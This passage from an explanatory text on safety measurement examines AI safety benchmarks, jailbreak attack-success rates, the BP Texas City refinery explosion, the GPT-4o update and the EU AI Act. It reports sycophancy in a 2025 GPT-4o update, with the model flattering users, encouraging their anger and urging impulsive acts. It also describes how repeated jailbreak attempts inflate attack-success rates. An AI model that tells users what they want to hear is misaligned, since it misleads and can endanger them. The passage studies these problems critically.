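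| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test items | 186 | 89% |
| Tests for known problems with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Reports mainly a pass or fail rate | about 166 | 79% |
| Tests single, isolated exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grades how severe a failure is | 36 | 17% |

The reviewers call these counts indicative. They define safety broadly, covering stereotypes as well as help with weapons, and their search could not find tests that companies keep private.

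### Easy to run, hard to interpret

A tester can write a set of prompts once and run them on every new model, which is a good way to check that an update has not brought back an old problem. But the prompts cover only problems the tester already knew about. Because they never change, developers can also train a model on them, so its score may improve while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Very few of the 210 benchmarks are designed to find problems nobody expected. One that is used test questions written by language models, and the results showed that models tend to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

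Pass or fail rates are easy to calculate and compare but, like accuracy, they count an insult and a recipe for poison equally. To distinguish between them, a benchmark's developers need a severity scale, which they have to defend to people who disagree about which harms are worse. The reviewers suggest borrowing from fields that already have one, such as trauma medicine, where doctors use the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Even with a scale, someone has to choose the weights, as the Princeton group did for agents' violations.

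Testing one exchange at a time costs less because it doesn't need a person or a simulated user to reply. But it leaves out users who rephrase a request after a refusal, or who ask for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time. In the Oxford-led study of medical chatbots, results on single written questions barely predicted how patients fared in conversation.

These choices weaken construct validity. Developers start with an idea such as "harmful", choose prompts to represent it, and reduce the model's answers to a number. The number is a proxy for the answers, which are a proxy for harm in use. Nobody knows, for example, whether halving a model's toxicity score halves the harm its users experience. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Almost all the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty,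 but usually only in a disclaimer.

### From a refusal rate to a frequency

The reviewers propose a simple way to connect a benchmark to real use. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They take refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, are:

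| Category | Refusal rate | Calculation | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.022 × 0.0005 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.049 × 0.0014 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.152 × 0.0079 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 0.194 × 0.0593 | 11,500 |

The model is only about 1.3 times as likely to fail to refuse a sexual request as a violent one. But people make sexual requests much more often, so the expected frequency of these failures is nearly ten times as high. A refusal rate alone does not show this effect of exposure.

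The calculation leaves out severity. If a harmful answer about self-harm were about 1,000 times as bad as an unrefused sexual request, the top and bottom rows would represent equal harm. AIR-Bench gives ambiguous answers half marks, and the formula counts these as failures because they are not refusals. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts. WildChat's users are not a random sample of the public. The reviewers say they want to show only that even rough prevalence figures can change how people interpret a benchmark.

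To bring in severity, the reviewers estimate what a chatbot company might pay each year for copyright infringement. Their example is a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests, or 3.65 million requests a year. They then use these figures:

- 1% of requests contain a known *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.
- GPT-4 Turbo fails 0.6% of the time when such a prompt asks for copyrighted material.
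- 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit.
- A typical court award is $31,591.

Multiplying these gives

3,650,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $13,800

The reviewers round each figure to a power or half-power of ten and get about $10,000. Several inputs are weak. Nobody has measured what share of jailbreaks seek copyrighted material, so the 1% covers jailbreaks of every kind. The lawsuit figure is the number of American copyright cases divided by a count of takedown notices.

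The estimate also depends heavily on the use of a typical award, which is an average on a logarithmic scale and so gives little weight to huge awards. An expected loss should use the ordinary average. In the reviewers' figures, awards range from a few hundred dollars to about $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the ordinary average is around $400,000, and the expected cost rises from $13,800 to about $180,000 a year. The reviewers chose typical severity deliberately and present the result as an illustration, but most of the expected cost comes from rare, very large awards, which a typical case does not represent.

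### Teenagers who ask chatbots for help

The reviewers also built a small benchmark to test how chatbots respond to American adolescents with mental-health problems. Some of its prompts state the problem directly, while others hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several messages. A language model grades the replies on a scale that psychologists use to assess therapists, covering skills such as building trust and responding to what the patient says. It gave the same grade as a human expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

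To estimate how often teenagers receive poor replies, the reviewers start with a survey-based figure of 5.4 million American teenagers who have used generative AI for mental-health advice. They multiply it by an assumed number of conversations a month, each platform's share of users and the rate of each problem. They estimate that ChatGPT shows too little empathy or understanding in 4.2% of teenagers' conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent, or about 100,000 conversations a month.

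They then calculate a "burden" by weighting each conversation by the severity of the situation and by how far the reply falls short. For suicide attempts that caused an injury, they report:

| Model | Platform share | Below-standard replies | Interactions per month | Burden | Relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ChatGPT) | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 7 |
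| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 give below-standard replies equally often, but the estimated burden is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 13 using the rounded figures in the table). Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of users. ChatGPT has 20 times as many interactions in the table as Claude, so its burden per interaction is about a third lower. Burden per interaction can differ even when failure rates are equal because it also depends on how bad each reply is.

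The Gemini row does not fit the reviewers' formula, in which exposure is proportional to platform share. With a 10% share, Gemini should have fewer than 8,000 interactions, but the table lists 14,000. At least one of these two figures is probably wrong, so the table is poor evidence for Gemini's relative burden of 7. The comparison between ChatGPT and Claude does not depend on that row.

Such an estimate could help a regulator decide which company's replies to examine first, since improving a widely used model would reach more teenagers. A parent would be wrong to conclude from it that ChatGPT is 14 times as dangerous for one child. The reviewers say the figure does not estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed. They also did not compare these teenagers with similar ones who had no chatbot, so the estimate cannot show whether the chatbots made anyone better or worse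 off.

### When a safety score measures capability

A safety score may rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how closely safety scores are related to capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

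ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The formula applies when there are no ties. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. Two examples, both used to measure alignment with human preferences, are MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Their correlations with capability were 0.79 and 0.62, while the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Their correlations with the amount of computing power used in training were 0.80 and 0.62. This is unsurprising because people tend to prefer answers from a more capable model. Ren and colleagues found a benchmark's correlation with capability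 hard to predict by argument alone, so they recommended that developers of new safety benchmarks report it.

A safety measure can be valid even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable agents pay fewer fraudsters, a perfect record of money wrongly paid would correlate with capability, and the retailer would still want to see it. The correlation matters more to someone who wants to know whether safety research has achieved anything beyond the general progress of models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

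The sample was also small, with only 26 models. The researchers treated correlations below 0.40 as low, but with a sample this size, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is probably greater because models from the same developer share data and training methods.

A related problem is that a model can score well on safety by being useless. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) advise looking at safety and capability scores together because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

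### A public safety grade

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to provide a safety grade that non-experts can understand. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of its benchmark, which tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 categories of content, including violent crime, weapons, suicide, hate, defamation and specialist advice on subjects such as health and law. MLCommons calls these "hazard categories", using "hazard" more loosely than safety engineers do.

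The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language. MLCommons keeps about half of them private to make it harder for developers to train their models on the test. MLCommons has fine-tuned several language models to judge whether each answer violates its standard, and people check a small proportion of the judgements. Each chatbot gets an overall grade from Poor to Excellent and a grade for each category.

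To be rated Excellent, a chatbot must give violating answers to no more than about 0.1% of prompts. The other grades depend on how its rate compares with that of a reference system. Suppose the chatbot's rate is 2% and the reference system's is 4%. If MLCommons later adopted a reference system with a rate of 2%, the same chatbot could get a lower grade without having changed.

A relative grade helps a company that has already decided to buy a chatbot choose one of the better ones, but it is less useful for deciding whether any chatbot is safe enough for the company's purpose. Even the fixed limit for Excellent applies to prompts that MLCommons wrote to provoke bad answers, so it does not show how often ordinary users will get bad answers.

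The overall grade also ignores severity. If the private set has 12,000 prompts, a rate of 0.1% allows 12 violating answers. These could all be instructions for making weapons, or all be detailed tax advice that the standard would have accepted if the chatbot had said it was not a professional. The grades for individual categories help because a buyer can check the category that matters most for its use.

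By October 2026, the benchmark had reached version 1.4. Maple and colleagues describe its new assessment standard, which scores most answers from 0 to 2 on two scales. The first measures whether the answer treats harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the second how much it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a score of 2 on either scale counts as a violation. An answer that condemns a crime and then gives detailed instructions for it scores 0 and 2, so it is a violation. An answer that gives only neutral background information scores 1 on both scales and passes.

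The two scales help people see why judges disagree, but the final result is still a yes or a no. AILuminate therefore shares several features the reviewers found in most safety benchmarks, including its reliance on single exchanges. Ghosh and colleagues say its results apply only to particular categories and uses, and that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety".

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

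Many safety benchmarks report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals for which an attack gets a model to misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of these rates often mean very little. For a fair comparison, they say, the rates have to describe quantities worth comparing, and each test has to measure its quantity accurately.

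One of their examples is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model from Meta. The new attack succeeded 89% of the time and the older one 31%. But the testers gave the older attack a single attempt at each goal. They gave the new one 392 attempts and used a separate model to pick out the most harmful answer. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, its chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts is

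1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Repetition can therefore make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by asking another Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful questions, 50 times each, with no attack. They set the model to vary its answers widely, and it gave at least one answer marked as harmful to 83% of the questions. In the study that supplied the questions, the best of 17 attacks had succeeded 88% of the time, although a different judge assessed the answers.

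Allowing many attempts is reasonable if the concern is an attacker with plenty of time, while a single attempt is more relevant to someone who asks once and accepts the answer. But an 89% success rate over hundreds of attempts doesn't show whether an attack is better than one that got a single try.

The prompts can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Several of the 160 questions were requests for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which few people would consider dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model could therefore answer nine of the ten without clearly breaking the policy.

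Judges make mistakes too, and their mistakes can differ between models. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose two models give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For model A, it detects 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. For model B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured rates are then

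A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%

B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

B looks considerably worse, although the two models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both overall. This can happen in practice. Other researchers found that judges often mistook safe responses for harmful ones when they were written in a way distinctive to Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model.

If people label a sample of each model's answers, they can estimate t and f and correct the result:

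α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 0.5.

False alarms matter most for the safest models. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers 0.1% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. So a grade that depends on a limit of 0.1% needs a judge that almost never flags a safe answer. Maple and colleagues report that the language models they used as judges tended to mark too many safe answers as unsafe.

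They also could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a success. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, while others require an answer that would actually help someone cause harm.

Their own benchmark avoids several of these problems. It gives each model the same 264 harmful prompts, both unchanged and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and uses the same judges throughout. Across eight openly available models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% on the unchanged prompts to 18.7% on the rewritten ones. The increase measures how much the attacks weakened the safeguards. But the researchers chose only prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two models in an earlier test, so 11.1% is not the rate at which these models give unsafe answers to harmful prompts in general.

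The models also differed widely around the average increase of 7.6 percentage points. The three smaller ones averaged an increase of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. The researchers have not determined which explanation is right.

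To find out which of two refund agents was easier to trick, the retailer would have to try the same tricks on both, the same number of times. It would also have to check a sample of each agent's responses by hand, in case the judge scored one agent more strictly.

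## Two companies that relied on the numbers they had: BP at Texas City and OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A misleading safety score does harm when someone bases a decision on it. BP and OpenAI both made such decisions, 20 years apart, and there are detailed public accounts of what people knew at the time. BP took a low rate of workplace injuries as evidence that its refinery in Texas City, Texas, was safe, until an explosion killed 15 people. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT because its tests and users' reactions looked good, although some of its testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days.

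### The explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet of liquid, but the true level was 158 feet. A backup alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed, passed through relief valves into an old vent stack and shot out of the top. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system, and injured another 180 people.

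Refinery engineers distinguish *personal safety*, which concerns injuries such as falls and cuts, from *process safety*, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP judged Texas City mainly by a measure of personal safety, the recordable injury rate:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 1 means one recordable injury a year per hundred workers. An injury is usually recordable if it needs more than first aid. BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. At a site with 1,800 full-time workers, about the number BP employed at Texas City, three deaths in a year would raise the rate by 0.17, the same as three cuts that needed stitches.

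Three people died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004. In July of that year, between the first death and the other two, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. BP executives later considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that its safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever.

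BP then set up an independent panel to examine its five American refineries. James Baker, the former US secretary of state, chaired the panel, and Nancy Leveson was a member. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007), the panel warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well. It accepted that BP had reduced injuries, but said the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable (quoted in CBS News, *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*).

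The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), similarly concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

### What BP counted and what it rewarded

BP had other figures, and some of them were getting worse:

| Measure at Texas City | Before the explosion | Counted towards bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 | Yes |
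| Process safety action items closed | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 (target 90%) | Not after 2003 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 a year, rising to 607 | No |

Action items are repairs and other fixes that safety reviews or investigations call for. The increase in leaks, from 399 to 607, was too large to be chance. If leaks happen independently, chance would typically change the count by about √(399 + 607), or 32, between two such years, but it rose by 208. BP might have become better at recording leaks, but someone should have checked whether that explained the increase.

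BP did not count some of the clearest warnings. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were not in any BP database, and only two of the eight led to a safety investigation.

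Other warnings came in words. Consultants who surveyed the refinery's staff in late 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about major accidents. The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

Cost categories made up 50% of the refinery's bonus plan, and safety made up 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the injury rate. Senior managers had separate performance contracts, which covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety. The refinery's process safety manager said that the closure rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. This suggests that the removal may have contributed to the fall, but the evidence comes from one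 site over two years, during which managers were also under pressure to cut costs.

Under its previous owner, Amoco, the Texas City refinery cut maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999. BP's refining executives then asked for another 25% cut to the 2005 budget, and the refinery's manager got less than half of that reversed. The consultants reported that managers were judged on injuries that happened during their tenure, whereas neglected equipment might fail after they had left. A better measure of process safety would have made the neglect harder to ignore, but BP would still have had to pay for the repairs.

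### How much of an injury rate is chance

Even as a measure of personal safety, the injury rate is less precise than it looks. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examine how much of it is random (TRIR stands for total recordable incident rate). They treat each hour worked as a trial with the same small chance of an injury. If a company can expect λ injuries in a year, the probability of exactly k is then

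λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Under the Poisson distribution, a company with 100 employees and a true rate of one injury per 100 employees per year has a 37% chance of no injuries in a given year, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. Its reported rate can therefore double or fall to zero without any change in its safety.

An analyst can also work backwards from the injuries to the rate. For rare events, the researchers' formula for a 95% confidence interval simplifies to roughly

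k + 1.92 ± 1.96√(k + 0.96)

A site with 1,800 workers and 18 injuries would report a rate of 1.0, but its true rate could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.58. If it had recorded 24 injuries the year before, chance alone could easily explain the drop. To measure a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

The researchers, working with leaders of ten construction companies, also analysed 17 years of injury records. They concluded that recordable injuries were almost entirely random and had no discernible association with deaths. They reported that the data covered over 3 trillion hours of work, which seems far too high, since it would require about 88 million people working full-time for all 17 years. The confidence intervals don't depend on that figure, but the finding about deaths depends on the data. A rate this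 noisy would show little association with deaths even if injuries and deaths shared some causes.

The injury rate also carries some information when researchers pool many companies. *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025), from a construction safety research group, found that companies that adopted a tool for spotting hazards had injury rates about 43% below their starting level. The group would probably not have detected such an effect if the rate were pure noise.

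At Texas City, chance variation in the injury count was probably a smaller problem than what the count measured. Even an exact count of falls and cuts would not have shown that workers kept overfilling a tower.

### Standard indicators for refineries

After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a standard set in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers:

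- Tier 1 covers the most serious releases, such as those that kill someone or exceed a set amount of material.
- Tier 2 covers smaller releases.
- Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as going outside a safe operating limit.
- Tier 4 covers day-to-day discipline, such as overdue inspections and unfinished action items.

Under this scheme, a 2004 fire at Texas City that caused $30 million in damage would have been a Tier 1 event. The high liquid levels during startups would have belonged in Tier 3, and the falling closure rate in Tier 4.

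The tiers involve a trade-off between comparing sites and getting early warning. Tier 1 events have common definitions, so companies can publish them and compare rates, but they are rare. A refinery with four in a year could have a true average anywhere from 1.6 to 10.3, so a good year proves little. Tier 3 and Tier 4 events are more common and come earlier, but each site defines many of them to suit its own equipment. Under the standard, they are therefore mainly for internal use.

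Refineries still have fatal accidents despite standard indicators. In 2022, a naphtha release and fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five sites the Baker panel had reviewed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the board's report on Toledo refers to Texas City. One accident cannot show whether such accidents have become rarer.

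### Why rewards move effort

The fall in Texas City's closure rate fits a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks that compete for the same effort, but can measure only one of them well. A strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other, so the employer may do better with a fixed salary.

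Suppose the retailer's clerk divides an eight-hour day between answering emails and checking refunds. The retailer can count emails but can't easily tell how carefully she checks. Her first four hours of emails are worth $200 an hour to the retailer, and any further hours $50. Her first four hours of checking prevent $500 an hour in wrong payments, and any further hours $100. On a fixed salary, she doesn't mind how she divides the day, so she follows instructions and spends four hours on each:

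4 × $200 + 4 × $500 = $2,800

The retailer then starts paying her $1 per email, and she spends all eight hours on emails:

4 × $200 + 4 × $50 = $1,000

Even if the bonus got her to fit ten hours' worth of emails into the day, the total would be only $1,100, before subtracting the bonus.

A clerk who cares about fraud might move only some of her time. The effect can also reverse if doing one task helps with the other. An engineer who clears up oil to prevent falls may notice the leak it came from. In 2004, staff in BP's safety programme reported 48,000 observations of people at work. BP could have hoped that these would also reveal process safety problems, but the programme did not usually cover anything related to process safety.

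Texas City's bonus plan gave cost five times the weight of safety. Under Holmström and Milgrom's model, the reward for cutting costs was therefore probably a bigger threat to maintenance than the reward for reducing injuries. Their model also suggests making different people responsible for cutting costs and for maintenance, so that a bonus for the first doesn't harm the second. BP had a separate process safety group, but it did not control the refinery's budget.

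Goodhart's law describes how a measure itself can become unreliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The clerk's email count was accurate even while she neglected the refunds, but if she started splitting each reply into three emails, the count would no longer measure even her work on emails.

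Injury rates can go wrong in the same way. Oguz Erkal and colleagues surveyed 72 companies and found that 24 tied pay to safety figures, 21 of them using the recordable injury rate. Some of these companies reported that workers became afraid to report injuries and that managers tried to get injuries reclassified. When one company stopped paying for a low rate, its recorded injuries rose significantly, which it took as a sign of better reporting. After research cast doubt on the rate, some companies considered other measures, and their recordable injury rates rose by about 30% on average. The researchers suggest that reporting improved there too, but say they have not established the cause. Some workplaces may have become more dangerous.

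Companies that pay for low injury rates told the researchers that the figures are easy to track and compare, and that clients often ask for them. The historian Theodore Porter suggests another reason in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that officials adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed detailed rules for cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and other opponents were attacking its projects. Nineteenth-century British actuaries, whose position was more secure, told Parliament that no formula could replace their judgement.

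According to Porter, a number can be persuasive because it protects the person who relies on it. A refinery manager who shuts down a unit on a hunch has to explain the lost production if nothing was wrong, while one who keeps it running can point to a good safety record.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had to choose whether to trust numbers or hunches. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company decided.

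OpenAI's offline evaluations tested skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused mostly on malicious users and on answers about subjects such as suicide and health. In the final A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared its ratings and usage with those of the old one.

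The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no deployment evaluation tracked it. The company decided that the testers' impressions were not enough to hold back the update.

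OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models to produce responses that score well on a mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

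The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people tend to approve of flattering replies, training on their approval makes the model more flattering, and people in an A/B test will then like the result. The training signal and the test had the same weakness, much as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

The test was also too small to reveal rare but serious harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, 5,000 people would do so in a week. A test with 100,000 users would probably include about one of them, who might well have given the reply a thumbs-up.

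The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". OpenAI also calls the release the wrong decision. But the testers had not identified the problem, and OpenAI does not report how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. An objection deserves much more weight if testers rarely object than if they object to every second update. OpenAI could have kept a record of the testers' doubts and how each update turned out, which would have helped it weigh their vague impression against the A/B test.

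OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy or a qualitative judgement. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even small changes.

Later evidence on the first promise comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. It included a sycophancy test on which the main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for a recent version of GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The result shows that the company now measures sycophancy before a major release, but not that a tester's doubts could stop a release.

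### Good reasons to prefer a number

Organisations often have good reasons to prefer what they can measure. A fast test is valuable when waiting would do harm, as when a developer has to fix a dangerous fault. A fixed rule can be fairer than a manager's impressions, especially for deciding an employee's pay. Published figures let outsiders hold a company to account, and the EU's AI Act requires some developers to declare their systems' accuracy. An elaborate study also uses money that could be spent on repairs.

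These are reasons to use a number only to judge what it measures. BP's injury rate was a reasonable, if imprecise, way to track falls and cuts. Its only advantage for judging the risk of an explosion was that it already existed. Kroll and colleagues give another example, a model that used patients' past healthcare costs, which were easy to get, to measure how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs.

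OpenAI had little reason to release the GPT-4o update quickly. It mentions no urgent need for the update, and a week's delay would have given staff time to find out what the testers had noticed. Nor did OpenAI need to hurry for the sake of fairness, since nobody's pay or rights depended on treating one update exactly like the last. The best argument for following the A/B test was accountability. If a few testers can veto a product for reasons they can't explain, their personal taste may decide what hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI could have addressed that concern before the release by having the testers explain their doubts and then investigating them.

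### Would more metrics solve the problem?

More metrics were part of what both companies needed. A sycophancy test might well have stopped the GPT-4o update, and a count of high liquid levels would have shown BP that its startups routinely went outside the gauge's range. Indicators like this count are especially useful because they track an assumption the design depends on.

But BP already had more metrics. Its process safety group tracked action items, equipment inspections and relief valve tests, and presented poor results to managers. Despite those results, managers could still earn bonuses for low costs and few injuries.

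Adding the figures to the bonus would have helped only up to a point. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff at Texas City often ticked off safety steps they had not completed. The 95% closure rate when closure counted towards bonuses may have partly reflected this practice. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, paying for a poorly measured task also makes employees' income depend partly on luck, so the employer has to keep that reward weak and may have to weaken the rewards for competing tasks as well.

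New metrics would also cover only known problems, as most safety benchmarks do. OpenAI had at least discussed sycophancy, so it could have tested for it. The next bad update may have a fault nobody has identified, and testers with a vague sense that something is wrong may be the first to notice.

More metrics also mean more false alarms. Suppose OpenAI ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a good update. The probability that at least one of them would do so is

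1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

OpenAI would have to decide in advance which flags and testers' doubts stop a release, who investigates them and what evidence would justify going ahead. It would hold back most of its good updates if any flag could block a launch, but managers free to dismiss a flag whenever the other results looked good could repeat the decision they made in April 2025.

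## The EU AI Act: accuracy declared as a figure, risk managed as a process

OpenAI decided how much weight to give its testers' doubts after it had seen the A/B results. The EU's AI Act will require developers to choose their test metrics and thresholds before they test a *high-risk* AI system, one that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from two of Europe's official standards bodies, gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

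The duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must declare a figure for the system's accuracy, but for risk it must follow a process and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as safety engineers do. It does not define accuracy or robustness, but it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. That purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so a provider has to specify these before it can describe how well its system performs.

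### A CV-screening tool under Article 15

Suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applications for recruiters. Under *Article 15*, the company must give the tool an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and declare its accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure for any of these, and for robustness it requires the tool to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults.

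The company tests the tool on 2,000 past applications, of which recruiters had judged 200 suitable. The tool passes 150 unsuitable applicants and rejects 50 suitable ones. That makes 200 errors, so its accuracy is 90%. An inspector can check that this figure appears in the instructions, then repeat the test to verify it.

But a tool that rejected everyone would also be 90% accurate, because it would be right about the 1,800 unsuitable applicants. The company could instead declare that its tool finds 75% of suitable applicants, or that 50% of the applicants it passes are suitable. All three figures are correct, and Article 15 doesn't specify which are relevant.

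The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets out what CEN and CENELEC must include in the standards. Under the request, accuracy should mean a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and "statistical accuracy" is only one possible metric. Providers should also consider the risks when they choose their metrics. On that reading, the company would have to declare at least the 75%.

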